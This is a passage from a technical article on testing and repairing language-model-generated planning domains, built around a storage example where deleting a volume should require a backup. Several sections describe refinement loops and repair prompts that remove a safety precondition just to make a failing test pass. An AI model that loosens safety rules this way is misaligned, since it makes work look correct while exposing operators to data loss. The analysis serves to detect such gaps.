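| refusal on an absent volume that is detached and backed up | 2 | `present`, `detached` | `present`, `detached`, `backed-up` |
| success on a present, detached volume without a backup | 1 | `present`, `detached` | `present`, `detached` |

The initial success eliminates every candidate that contains a negation, which leaves the eight subsets of the three positive conditions. To get the refusal on an attached volume, a tester takes a snapshot and tries to delete the volume without detaching it. This eliminates the four candidates that do not contain `detached`, because they would have allowed the deletion. The refusal on an absent volume is just as easy to get, by deleting a volume and then trying to delete it again. Two candidates remain, and they differ in whether deletion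 requires a backup.

Each refusal is informative because exactly one condition was false. If the tester had skipped the snapshot and tried to delete a volume that was both attached and without a backup, the storage system would still have refused, but six candidates would have remained instead of four. The least restrictive would have been `detached` alone and `backed-up` alone, since either condition would explain the refusal. A tester might take the refusal as evidence that the storage system protects volumes without backups.

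The obvious next experiment is to delete a detached volume that has no backup. The storage system deletes it, so the update rule removes `backed-up` from the strictest candidate, which then matches the least strict one. Aineto and Scala prove that when this happens, the remaining candidate is the true precondition. Here it is the precondition that the storage system enforces, but the operators need one that also requires a backup. Their paper does not discuss rules that an environment leaves unenforced, but the loss of the safe candidate follows from their update rule.

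Only a rule from outside the tests can keep that candidate. Suppose the operators forbid deleting a volume without a backup, and the tester records this as a refusal instead of trying the deletion. This rules out the looser candidate and leaves the intended precondition. If the tester records both the operators' refusal and the storage system's success, no candidate fits, since one state cannot both satisfy and violate the same precondition. Aineto and Scala call this a *collapse* and take it as a sign that the observations contain errors or that the true precondition is not among the candidates. Neither explanation applies here. The deletion is possible but not allowed, so a tester who wants the intended domain has to let the operators' refusal override the success.

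### When matching the environment removes a rule

Many refinement loops have no such override. Huang and colleagues observe that automated feedback methods often assume access to the "ground-truth" environment. Treating the environment as ground truth works well for physical preconditions, but it gives the wrong answer for safety preconditions, because a domain that forbids something the environment permits then looks too strict.

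A loop tends to remove a safety rule if it tries actions that the domain forbids and treats each one that the environment performs as a fault in the domain. The loop of Mahdavi and colleagues does both when it replays walks from the environment in the domain, so its walk score is higher for the storage domain without the backup rule than for the one with it.

While the backup rule is in place, a loop that only executes plans from its own domain never deletes a volume without a backup, so feedback from the storage system gives the model no reason to remove the rule. But if the model leaves the rule out, or drops it while fixing something else, no feedback will prompt the model to add it.

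The system in *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) goes further by discarding rules that do not improve its predictions. It uses a language model to predict whether each of an agent's actions will succeed, and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. The language model then extracts rules from the agent's experience, for example that making an item fails unless a table is nearby, and turns them into short Python functions. To find a small set of rules that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible, the system repeatedly adds the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. It stops when no rule corrects any more or the set reaches its size limit. The original *WALL-E* (2024) also selected rules by how many wrong predictions they covered.

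WALL-E 2.0 reached a 98 percent success rate in ALFWorld after four rounds of learning, but its criterion for selecting rules does not favor safety preconditions that the environment leaves unenforced. Suppose the system managed storage volumes and its language model sensibly predicted that deleting a volume without a backup would fail. The storage system would carry out the deletion, so the prediction would count as wrong. A rule that deletion succeeds on any present, detached volume would correct that prediction and therefore be kept. A rule that deletion fails without a backup could correct a wrong prediction only by coincidence, for instance on a volume that was also attached, and the rule about attached volumes would already cover that case. Zhou and colleagues did not test a rule of this kind.

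### Testing each safety condition

A reviewer can look for both gaps with the same procedure:

1. For each action, list the conditions that must hold for the action to be safe.
2. For each condition, find a test state in which that condition is false and all the action's other preconditions are true.
3. Record who or what would refuse the action in that state.
4. Delete the precondition from a copy of the domain, rerun the tests and see whether any result changes.

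#### Listing the conditions

The list cannot come from the generated domain, which may lack the rule in question. The description that the language model worked from is a natural place to start, but it may also be incomplete. Huang and Zhang (2024) point out in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that the more naturally people write, the more they leave for the reader to infer. Someone describing how a robot picks up a block would probably not add that its hand is then no longer empty. In their experiments, language models did worse on natural descriptions than on ones that spelled out every precondition and effect. It is therefore better to ask the storage operators what would have to be true before they let someone else delete a volume.

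Space missions already keep lists of safety rules, which NASA engineers call *flight rules*. According to *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, these are typically a plain text document that accompanies the mission scenarios. One example in the paper is that all of a rover's instruments must be stowed while it moves. People checked each plan for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity against the flight rules by hand before uploading it.

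#### Finding the test states

The most critical aviation software must meet a testing standard called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must make every condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition changes the outcome on its own. For an action with *n* separate preconditions, *n* + 1 states are enough: one where all the preconditions hold, and one for each precondition where only that one is false. `delete` has three preconditions, so it needs four of its eight possible states. These are the same four states as in the version-space example, because a learner also gains the most information about a condition from a test that isolates it.

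If a tester derives these states from the preconditions in the domain file, they will not include the state for a missing precondition. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, avoid this by deriving tests from the flight rules. Their tool translates each rule into extra constraints on a planning problem, so that the planner searches for the test. In a positive test, the planner should find a plan that follows the rule. In a negative test, it searches for a plan that breaks the rule, and the domain contains an error if it finds one. For the stowing rule, that would be a plan in which nothing is wrong until the rover moves with an instrument out.

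An ordinary planning goal is enough to test the storage rule. Starting from a state in which the volume is present and has no backup, the reviewer gives the planner the goal that the volume is gone and `backed-up` is false. With the faulty `delete` action, the planner returns `detach`, `delete`, which reveals the error and gives the reviewer a test for it. The intended domain has no such plan, because deletion requires a backup and no action can make `backed-up` false again once the volume is gone.

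Finding no plan is weaker evidence than finding one. As Raimondi and colleagues explain, a planner may run out of time or memory, and some planners stop without a plan even though one exists. A rule can also hold trivially. A domain in which the rover never moves satisfies the stowing rule, and one in which nobody can delete anything satisfies the backup rule, so the reviewer should also confirm that the planner can delete a volume that has a backup. The PDVer demonstration covers three formulas in a competition domain about rovers, so it shows that the method works but not how many errors it would find in practice.

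*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) proposes counting a rule violation only if it occurs in a plan that reaches the goal. An unrestricted search can return action sequences that no planner would produce, because they do not lead to the goal of any actual task. Suppose the goal is a volume that is present and backed up. Without the backup rule, the domain still permits `detach`, `delete`, but no plan for this goal can delete the volume, because no action restores it. The restricted search would therefore report no problem. This avoids false alarms when the goals are known in advance, but a domain for an agent that will receive new goals later needs the unrestricted search as well.

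#### Recording who refuses

The record separates conditions that the environment enforces from rules that it does not. If the environment enforces a condition, it rejects the action when the tester runs it in the test state, and the refinement loop can use that rejection. If the environment would allow the action, the entry should name the person or document that the rule comes from, and the tester should write a negative plan, which is a plan that the domain should reject.

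The refusal can also be built into the test environment. Gong and colleagues used a layer of code to replace the games' vague messages with specific ones. A similar layer around a simulated storage system could reject deletions when there is no backup, and the loop would then treat the missing rule like any other execution error. The test has to use simulated storage or disposable volumes, because running it without the layer destroys data.

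#### Deleting the precondition

The last step is to check the tests themselves, using a method software engineers call *mutation analysis*. *Specification Mutation for Test Generation and Analysis* (Okun, 2004) describes this as making small changes to a program or specification and choosing tests that distinguish each changed version, or *mutant*, from the original. *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing* (2018) explains that if a tester deletes a predicate from a program in the logic language Prolog and every test still passes, then no test covers that predicate.

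The intended storage domain has seven preconditions, so removing one at a time gives seven mutants. The positive plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` detects none of them, since removing a precondition never makes a plan fail. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher likewise found that their repairs from positive plans alone missed deleted preconditions. Adding the negative plan with the stale backup (`snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete`) detects only the mutant without the backup rule. Detecting all seven takes a negative plan for each. Unless the table notes otherwise, the volume starts present, attached and without a backup.

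| Deleted precondition | Negative plan that detects the deletion | What refuses the last step |
|---|---|---|
| `present` in `snapshot` | `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, `snapshot` | storage system |
| `present` in `detach` | `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, `detach` | storage system |
| `present` in `write` | `write`, on a volume that starts out absent and not detached | storage system |
| `not detached` in `write` | `detach`, `write` | storage system |
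| `present` in `delete` | `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, `delete` | storage system |
| `detached` in `delete` | `snapshot`, `delete` | storage system |
| `backed-up` in `delete` | `detach`, `delete` | only the operators' rule |

The third row needs an unusual starting state, in which a volume is absent but not detached. A volume that starts out present can never reach that state, because it has to be detached before anyone can delete it and no action reattaches it. If all problems start with present volumes, deleting `present` from `write` makes no difference to any plan. A tester who doesn't realize this might spend a long time looking in vain for a test that reveals the change.

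Published work on planning domains offers parts of this procedure. Mahdavi and colleagues removed random terms from correct domains, in effect performing a mutation analysis with a planner as the only test. *D-VAL* (2021) presents a tool that decides whether two domains are functionally equivalent, meaning they can solve the same problems. Its evaluation uses deliberately altered competition domains, such as a logistics domain without its action for flying aeroplanes. When a deletion changes no test result, a tool like this can help by showing whether the two versions differ. But it can miss differences that matter to a negative plan. For example, without `present`, the `delete` action can apply to a volume that is already gone, which leaves the state unchanged and makes no new problem solvable.

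*Coverage Criteria for Model-Based Testing using Property Patterns* (2014) is not about planning, but it includes the closest match to deleting a single precondition, a mutation that replaces each condition in a conjunction with "true". The mutation is used to generate tests that try to trigger events that should be impossible, as negative plans do for a planning domain. None of these works deletes a planning domain's preconditions one at a time to grade its tests, but a short script can do it.

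If removing a safety precondition changes no test result, the record from the third step can help explain why. If the storage system would refuse the action, the suite probably lacks a test that reaches the right state, and the planner can search for one. If nothing would refuse it, the tester needs a negative plan based on the operators' rule, because another run on the storage system would only confirm that the deletion works. In either case, the precondition should stay in the domain. Tests that cannot detect its removal do not show that it is unnecessary, and a later round of the refinement loop could remove it and no test would fail.

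## Finding effects that are wrong but never exercised

A safety precondition works only if the domain correctly tracks the fact it refers to. The seven negative plans in the last table detect the removal of any precondition from the storage domain, including the backup rule. But they all still give the right result when `write` lacks its delete effect, because no write succeeds in any of them. Without that effect, `delete` still requires a backup, but an outdated one satisfies the requirement.

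### How an effect leaves no trace

A test can miss a wrong effect because the action never occurs in it. The action may also occur only when the fact already has the value the effect would set, as when an agent writes to a volume that has no backup to make stale. Or the fact may get the wrong value, but no later precondition or goal depends on it before the test ends or another action overwrites it.

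Some actions apply only in states that are hard to reach. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares learned domains with the originals by checking which new states each action produces. In larger problems of the Satellite benchmark, a breadth-first search first reaches states only a few actions from the start, and `take_image` does not apply in any of them. The evaluation therefore used test states collected from walks through each problem, with an equal share for every action.

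Software testers have measured how often the other causes matter. In *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) emptied the bodies of methods in 15 Java projects and studied 312 cases in which a test ran the emptied method and the whole suite still passed. In 63 percent of these cases, emptying the method changed the program's state during the existing tests, but no test detected the change. The planning equivalent is to remove all of an action's effects and rerun the tests, which takes minutes and would show that nothing in the storage suite depends on the effects of `write`.

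Repair methods that respond only to failed tests do not correct such effects. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher report results for a symbolic algorithm that looks for the smallest set of atomic repairs satisfying every test. On competition domains with randomly added and removed preconditions and effects, its repairs passed every test by design but included only 41 percent of the true corrections on average. The missed corrections may involve errors that no test exposed, or errors for which a different repair satisfied the same test. The averages do not separate the two.

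### Spurious add effects and missing delete effects

A *spurious add effect* makes a fact true in the domain when the action does not make it true in reality. Suppose a language model gives `detach` the extra effect `backed-up`, perhaps because, according to the description, operators usually back up a volume when they detach it. `delete` still has all three of its preconditions, but detaching a volume with no backup now produces the state {present, detached, backed-up}, which satisfies them. `detach`, `delete` is therefore a valid plan in the domain.

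The earlier planner search does not reveal this error. It looks for a plan that ends with the volume gone and `backed-up` false, but in the faulty domain `detach` has already made `backed-up` true. No such plan exists, so the backup rule appears to hold.

A *missing delete effect* leaves a fact true in the domain after the action has made it false in the world. The table shows one sequence in the intended domain and in the domain where `write` lacks its delete effect.

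| Step | Intended domain | Faulty domain |
|---|---|---|
| start | present | present |
| `snapshot` | present, backed-up | present, backed-up |
| `write` | present | present, backed-up |
| `detach` | present, detached | present, detached, backed-up |
| `delete` | rejected | accepted |

The storage system carries out all four steps and loses everything written since the snapshot. The planner search also finds no error, because `backed-up` stays true once the volume has a snapshot.

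A planner would not add an unnecessary write to a plan, but real tasks often require one. Suppose a volume already has a backup, and the task is to write a final log entry, then retire the volume. If we add a fact to record that the entry exists, the intended domain needs at least four steps, such as `write`, `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`. The faulty domain also accepts the shorter plan `write`, `detach`, `delete`.

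Missing add effects and spurious delete effects usually make a domain too strict, but they can make it too permissive when a precondition requires a fact to be false. For example, suppose `write` requires that the volume not be detached. If `detach` lacks its add effect, the domain accepts a plan that runs `detach` and then `write`. It also rejects every deletion of a volume that starts out attached.

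### Which effects fit an observation

Aineto and Scala apply their version-space method to effects as well as preconditions. For this purpose a state lists every fact either as true or as negated, so a storage state always has three entries. If an action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, a set of effects *h* is consistent with that transition exactly when

s′ \ s ⊆ h ⊆ s′

The left side contains the entries that changed, which must be in *h* because facts change only through effects. The right side rules out anything that is not true in the new state, since an effect would have made it true. An entry that did not change may or may not be in *h*. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) uses the same condition as two rules, one for what must be an effect and one for what cannot be.

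Over several transitions, the required effects are the union of all the changes, and the permitted effects are the intersection of all the new states. If *k* permitted effects are not required, 2^k candidate effect sets remain. Refused actions don't reduce that number because they produce no new state.

In the following table every volume is present and attached when the trial begins.

| Trials so far | Required effects | Other permitted effects | Candidates |
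|---|---|---|---|
| `detach` on a backed-up volume | `detached` | `present`, `backed-up` | 4 |
| the same, plus `detach` on a volume without a backup | `detached` | `present` | 2 |
| `write` before any snapshot | none | `present`, not `detached`, not `backed-up` | 8 |
| the same, plus `write` after a snapshot | not `backed-up` | `present`, not `detached` | 4 |

After the first trial of `detach`, two of the four candidates wrongly add `backed-up`. Repeating the trial on other backed-up volumes does not rule out those two, because a volume that had a backup before still has one afterwards. The positive plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` detaches only backed-up volumes. Detaching a volume without a backup rules out both candidates, because `backed-up` is false in the new state and so cannot be an effect.

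Trying `write` before any snapshot changes nothing. Four of the eight candidate effect sets lack the delete effect, including the empty set, in which writing has no effect. Trying `write` after a snapshot visibly makes `backed-up` false, and the four remaining candidates all include that effect.

These counts assume that an action has the same effects wherever it applies. PDDL also allows *conditional effects*, which occur only in some states. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type, so trials on other patients never show the reaction. They prove that learning a useful safe domain with conditional effects can take exponentially many samples, but make the problem manageable by limiting how many facts a condition may contain. In the storage example, detaching might flush unsaved data to the disk, which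 would make the backup stale only if there was unsaved data. A tester would need to try detaching a backed-up volume with unsaved data, and would think to do so only if they suspected that unsaved data matters.

### Differences that do no harm

The last two candidates for `detach`, {detached} and {detached, present}, give the same result in every trial. `detach` applies only to a volume that is already present, so adding `present` changes nothing. The four remaining candidates for `write` differ only in whether they include `present` and `not detached`. Both are preconditions of `write`, so a reviewer can ignore those differences too.

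Aineto and Scala prove a general version of this. Any two effect sets that fit the observations differ only in conditions that the strictest fitting precondition already requires, so a domain with that precondition behaves the same with either set. This holds even after the first trial of `detach`. The only volume in that trial had a backup, so the strictest precondition requires one, and an effect that adds `backed-up` is redundant.

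Language models normally write a precondition that looks right rather than the strictest one, and for `detach` the one that looks right is `present` alone. With that precondition, the otherwise redundant effect can record a backup that was never made. The same error can appear during a repair if a model removes an unnecessary `backed-up` precondition from `detach`, which turns a harmless effect into a permissive error. Anyone who loosens a precondition therefore has to recheck the action's effects.

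Some methods avoid the ambiguity by restricting how people write actions. In *D-VAL*, an add effect may not repeat a precondition, and every delete effect must also be a precondition. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) assumes that a domain is *well-formed*, meaning that an action's preconditions include the opposite of each of its effects. Every successful action then changes every fact in its effects, so comparing the full states before and after one execution reveals all of the action's effects.

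In the storage domain, only `delete` is well-formed, since an agent can take a second snapshot, detach a volume that is already detached, or write twice in a row. Adding the precondition `backed-up` would make `write` well-formed, but it would be a restrictive error because it would prevent writes to volumes without a current backup. Splitting `write` into two actions, one for volumes with a current backup and one for the rest, would keep the meaning and make the delete effect explicit.

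Well-formedness is still useful for finding effects worth testing. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes checking it by hand. If the opposite of an effect is not a precondition, the tester checks whether the action could ever apply when the effect already holds. In the Ferry domain, boarding a car does not explicitly require the car to be off the ferry, but it does require the car to be at some location. A car on the ferry is not at any location, so it cannot be boarded again. The Satellite domain fails the check. In the storage domain, three effects fail it, and for each, a tester should look for a state in which it makes a difference.

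### Full states and bare success or failure

If an environment returns the full state after every action, a tester can compare it with the state that the domain predicts and detect a wrong effect as soon as it alters a value. If the environment returns only success or failure, the tester can detect the error only if the wrong value also changes whether a later action applies or the goal holds. Mutation testers make the same distinction. According to *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024), a test kills a mutant weakly if the faulty statement produces a wrong state, and strongly if the wrong state also leads to wrong output.

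Suppose a volume starts without a backup, the plan is `detach`, `snapshot`, `delete`, and `detach` has the spurious effect `backed-up`. After `detach`, the domain model predicts a backup that does not exist. `snapshot` then creates a real one, so the predicted and actual states agree again before `delete` checks for a backup. Comparing the full states after `detach` reveals the error, which a test that records only success or failure would miss.

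Failures are also harder to interpret than states. Oswald and colleagues point out that when an action does not apply, its precondition may be wrong or an earlier action may lack an effect. If `snapshot` lacks its add effect, the plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` fails at `delete`. A model given only this message might remove the backup rule from `delete` instead of correcting `snapshot`. With the intermediate states, the missing effect is plain after the first step. As *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019) explains, a learner can derive effects from what changes in each step if it has these states. With only the first and last states, it has to search for a set of actions and a plan that together explain them.

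The storage system never checks `backed-up`, so nothing about that fact can be learned from whether actions succeed or fail. Even a method built to learn from action sequences alone would not recover it. The 2024 method of Gösgens and colleagues proposes hidden facts and rejects any that two consecutive actions would have to change in the same direction. The storage system allows two writes in a row, so the method would reject a fact that `snapshot` makes true and `write` makes false.

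A tester may not need to see every fact, however. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) studies cases in which the learner sees some facts fully, others only locally and the rest never. In a package delivery domain, it can be enough to see the agent's position, the layout of the grid and any package in the agent's cell. The learner infers when the agent is holding a package. The method also assumes well-formed actions, so its guarantees don't carry over to the storage domain, but there too only one fact, `backed-up`, is worth observing.

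A storage system may report that a snapshot exists but not whether it is current. If the test code sets `backed-up` to true whenever a snapshot exists, the fact stays true after a write, and the observed states will match the faulty domain. To detect the error, the test code has to compare the time of the last snapshot with the time of the last write.

State comparisons also have to run after successful actions. In *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), a language model receives a record of executed skills and has to explain why the observed effect differed from the expected one, including whether the domain is missing an effect. But the prompt is for cases in which the last skill failed, which excludes a write that succeeds but silently makes a backup stale.

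### A coverage table for effects

A reviewer can find the remaining gaps with a table that has a row for each effect. One column lists the tests in which the effect changes a value, and another lists the tests in which something then reads that value. A table built only from the domain file would omit any effect missing from that file, so the reviewer should go through every pair of an action and a fact and write down what ought to happen. The storage domain has twelve such pairs. Four of them are effects in the intended domain, and in the other eight the action must not change the fact.

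Suppose the suite contains two positive plans, both starting with an attached volume that has no backup. Test A is `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete`, and test B is `detach`, `snapshot`, `delete`. The table shows the four effects and the one other pair that could make the backup rule appear satisfied.

| What should happen | Tests in which an error would alter the state | Tests in which something then reads the fact | Negative plan to add |
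|---|---|---|---|
| `snapshot` makes `backed-up` true | A, B | A, B (`delete`) | none needed |
| `detach` makes `detached` true | A, B | A, B (`delete`) | none needed |
| `delete` makes `present` false | A, B | A, B (the goal) | none needed |
| `write` makes `backed-up` false | none | none | `snapshot`, `write`, `detach`, `delete`, failing at step 4 |
| `detach` leaves `backed-up` false | B | none, because `snapshot` overwrites it | `detach`, `delete`, failing at step 2 |

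Of the seven pairs not shown, six concern `present` or `detached`. The storage system enforces conditions on both facts, so a wrong value can at least lead to a refusal. The seventh pair is `delete` and `backed-up`, which does not matter here because nothing reads `backed-up` once the volume is gone. It would matter if the domain had an action for restoring volumes.

A script can fill in most of the table. It runs each test, records the state before and after every action, and marks the tests in which the fact started with the opposite value. It then looks for the first later action or goal that depends on the fact, and stops if another action sets the fact first. The recorded states should come from the environment or a person where possible, because an error elsewhere in the generated domain can make the states computed from it wrong.

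A read counts only if the wrong value would change the test's result. In a correct plan, `backed-up` is always true when `delete` reads it, so a domain that wrongly makes it true gives the same result. More positive plans would therefore not fill the gaps in the last two rows. Filling them requires a test in which `delete` should be rejected.

If full states are available, an entry in the first test column is enough. Test B then covers the last row, and the only new run needed is `snapshot` followed by `write` on a disposable volume, with a check that `backed-up` is false afterwards. Unlike the negative plans, this run deletes nothing.

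## Judging a repair that makes the tests pass

Once a test has exposed an error, the language model has to edit the domain, and the edit can do more harm than the error did. For example, if the `snapshot` action lacks its add effect `backed-up`, the known-good plan `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` fails at its third step. The model can make the plan pass by adding the missing effect to `snapshot`, but also by removing the `backed-up` precondition from `delete`.

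### Why a failing plan invites loosening

Preconditions only determine whether the next action in a plan can be applied, and don't change the states the plan passes through. Removing a precondition can therefore turn a rejected plan into an accepted one, but adding one never can.

Repair algorithms have this asymmetry built in. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) starts from a plan that a person knows to be good but the domain rejects. Its method may remove preconditions and may add or remove effects, but it never adds a precondition. That is sensible, since a plan that ought to work gives no grounds for a new restriction. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) leaves out added preconditions for the same reason. As a result, every edit these methods can make could cause the domain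 to accept plans it used to reject.

A language model can add preconditions, but its instructions tend to favor removing restrictions. When the planner finds no plan, Laule and colleagues address the model as an expert at "fixing unsolvable PDDL domain and problem files". A refinement prompt in *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) includes the instruction to "apply all necessary fixes to make the problem solvable". Deleting the backup rule from the broken storage domain fully satisfies both prompts.

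Automatic debuggers can make the same mistake. *Fixing PDDL Domains Using Delta Debugging* describes one that looks for faulty preconditions by testing variations of a domain. If the test is whether a planner finds a plan, the storage domain passes as soon as `delete` no longer requires a backup, so the backup rule looks like the fault.

No published study seems to have counted how often language-model repair loops loosen a precondition to make a failed test pass. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers damage a correct domain and check whether a repair method undoes the damage.

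### Three edits that fix the same plan

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher define a *repair set* as a collection of atomic repairs, each of which adds or removes one precondition or effect. A repair set is valid if no repair in it undoes another, so the order of the repairs doesn't matter.

In the broken storage domain, the plan starts in the state {present}. `snapshot` leaves the state unchanged, and `detach` changes it to {present, detached}. The only unmet precondition of `delete` is then `backed-up`, so exactly three atomic repairs make the plan valid: adding `backed-up` to the effects of `snapshot`, adding it to the effects of `detach`, or removing it from the preconditions of `delete`.

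| Edit | Shortest plan for deleting an attached volume without a backup | Plan `snapshot`, with the goal that the volume is backed up | Plan `detach`, `delete` |
|---|---|---|---|
| give `snapshot` the add effect `backed-up` | three steps, including `snapshot` | accepted | rejected at step 2 |
| give `detach` the add effect `backed-up` | `detach`, `delete` | rejected, goal not reached | accepted |
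| remove `backed-up` from the preconditions of `delete` | `detach`, `delete` | rejected, goal not reached | accepted |

Only the edit to `snapshot` is right. The edit to `detach` records a backup that nobody made, and the edit to `delete` drops the rule. With either of these two edits, the shortest plan has two steps and skips the backup. The test whose failure prompted the repair passes in all three versions, so a loop that stops at the first pass would accept whichever edit it tried first.

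A shorter test plan would have allowed fewer repairs. If the operators supply the one-step plan `snapshot`, with the goal that the volume is backed up, only the edit to `snapshot` makes the plan valid. The longer plan allows three repairs because two more actions come between the missing effect and the failure. It therefore helps to end a failing plan where the missing fact should first appear and make that fact the goal.

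Even the short test can miss an unnecessary edit. A model told to apply "all necessary fixes" may correct `snapshot` and also remove the backup rule, and no positive plan will fail because of the removal.

### Searching for the smallest repair set

With no limit on the number of edits, repair is trivial. As Lin and colleagues point out, one can always empty the preconditions of every action in the plan and have the last action add the whole goal. They therefore look for a repair set with as few edits as possible, which at least rules out surplus ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

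1. Run the plan and find the first action that does not apply, together with a fact it needs and does not have.
2. Collect every edit that could cure this failure: removing the precondition, adding the fact to an earlier action, or removing the delete effect that took the fact away. At least one edit in this collection, called a *conflict*, has to be in the repair set.
3. Choose the smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every conflict found so far. Apply it to the original domain and run the plan again.
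4. If the plan still fails, add the new conflict and repeat.

For the storage plan, the first run produces a single conflict containing exactly the three edits in the table. Each edit alone is a smallest repair set. According to Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, the algorithm returns an arbitrary one when several smallest repair sets exist.

Counting edits sometimes favours the right repair. In an example from Lin and colleagues, removing the unmet preconditions of a four-step plan takes three edits, whereas correcting the effects of one action takes two. The same would happen in the storage domain if it had a `restore` action that, like `delete`, required a backup, and the operators supplied a second good plan, `snapshot`, `restore`. Removing the backup precondition would then take two edits, one for `delete` and one for `restore`, while correcting `snapshot` would still take one.

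But the smallest repair can also be the wrong one. Suppose the domain has a second way of making a backup, `copy-offsite`, and the model left the add effect out of both `snapshot` and `copy-offsite`. The good plans are `snapshot`, `detach`, `delete` and `copy-offsite`, `detach`, `delete`. The correct repair takes two edits, but dropping the backup rule takes only one, as does adding the false effect to `detach`. A method that always picks the smallest set of edits will therefore return a wrong repair. Whether the smallest repair is correct depends on how many actions supply a fact compared with how many need it. A safety precondition often guards a single dangerous action, so it can be removed with one edit.

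To test their method, Lin and colleagues damaged 38 competition domains. They introduced one error into each of 10, 30 or 50 percent of the actions, either an extra precondition, an extra effect or a missing effect. They never removed a precondition, because a good plan could not have revealed the loss. The method solved all but one of 5,460 cases with a single plan within half a second. About 73 percent of its edits in those cases corrected an introduced error, and about 76 percent did when several plans shared a domain. The repaired domains accepted every plan, but roughly one edit in four changed something that had not been wrong.

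Lin and colleagues don't regard these percentages as a measure of their method. They argue that someone with a real domain doesn't know what its errors are, and can say which repair they prefer but can't prove that it is correct. They intend a person to review each suggestion, forbid the implausible ones and run the search again. The method is helpful when used this way. An operator who sees "remove `backed-up` from `delete`" will probably reject it. A refinement loop that applies suggestions automatically skips the human review that the method relies on.

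Newer work has mostly made the search more flexible and fast enough that speed is no longer the obstacle. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot turn it into a constraint problem in which each possible edit is an on/off variable. A solver allows zero edits, then one, then two, until the plan works. Within a minute, this method solved 4,648 of 4,655 cases, compared with 4,623 for the older method. It also accepts plans with some arguments left open, such as "delete some volume". It solved nearly all of 440 such cases at each level of openness, while the complete version of the previous method solved between 102 and 275.

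Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot count all edits equally but mention that weights could express preferences. A heavy weight on removing preconditions from `delete` would protect the backup rule in the storage example. But the right effect on `snapshot` and the false one on `detach` would still tie.

### Repairs that only add missing effects

*A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) leaves preconditions unchanged and assumes that a problem is unsolvable because some actions lack effects. The user supplies the domain and the problem but no plan. A program rewrites them as a new planning task in which the planner, after applying an action, may add an effect to it at a penalty. The resulting plan reaches the goal and lists the effects the planner had to add.

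The penalties steer the planner away from silly repairs. The first new effect on an action carries a penalty of 30, or 50 if the action already deletes the same fact. A further effect on the same action adds 250 or 450, to keep the planner from putting all the new effects on one action. Adding the goal itself as an effect adds another 150, and each use of a repaired action adds 5.

The method requires goals to be facts that hold, so in this version of the storage example `delete` adds a fact `gone`, which is the goal. Adding `backed-up` as an effect of `snapshot` carries a penalty of 30, plus 5 for using it once, for a total of 35. Adding it to `detach` also totals 35, so the two repairs tie. Adding it to `write` totals 55 because `write` deletes that fact. The method has the advantage that it can never drop the backup rule, but it may make the rule worthless by adding a false effect to `detach`,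 depending on how the planner breaks ties.

Gragera and colleagues found this kind of misplacement when they took seven competition domains with ten problems each, removed one to four effects that the problems needed, and compared the repairs with the originals. An optimal planner solved 55 percent of the repair tasks. Average precision, the share of added effects that were right, exceeded 0.75 in 59 percent of the combinations of domain and number of removed effects. That figure rose to 85 percent when a correct fact counted as right even if it was added to the wrong action. In the one Barman task with four missing effects that the optimal planner solved, every added fact was correct but was added to the wrong action.

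Goldminer shows the limits of assigning weights to repairs. Its problems have a single goal fact, and the random removals usually broke the action that achieves it. The lowest-weight repair was to add the goal fact to some action, despite the extra weight on that edit, even when other actions were broken too.

The method also treats surplus preconditions as missing effects, because it can only add effects. If `delete` wrongly required a fact that no action supplies, the right repair would be to remove that precondition. The method would instead make some action supply the fact, which would lift the restriction but give that action a false effect.

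Gragera and colleagues warn that their repairs may be over-fitted to the given problem. In automatic program repair, too, a patch can pass every test and still break behaviour that no test covers. One response is to use more problems. In *One Repair to Rule Them All*, Gragera and Muise (2024) collect a repair for each problem separately and then search for one repaired domain that covers the full set. In *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2025) study observed actions as an input between a complete plan and no plan.

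More problems help if one of the tied repairs cannot solve them. For example, a second storage problem could ask for a volume that is backed up and still attached. The repair that adds the false effect to `detach` cannot solve it, because no action reattaches a volume. Adding ten more deletion problems would not break the tie.

### Passing the tests and finding the true corrections

The full results of Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's experiment with damaged competition domains show that a repair can pass the tests and still be far from the true corrections. The 12 domains contain errors in both directions, and the tests include both positive and negative plans. The benchmark comes from *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025), which extended the smallest-repair search to negative plans and therefore allows it to add preconditions.

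Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher compared this symbolic method with open-weight language models. Precision is the share of proposed edits that are true corrections, and recall is the share of true corrections that a method proposed. The researchers calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each domain and then averaged the scores.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of tests passed |
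|---|---|---|---|---|
| symbolic search for the smallest repair set | .69 | .41 | .49 | 1.00 |
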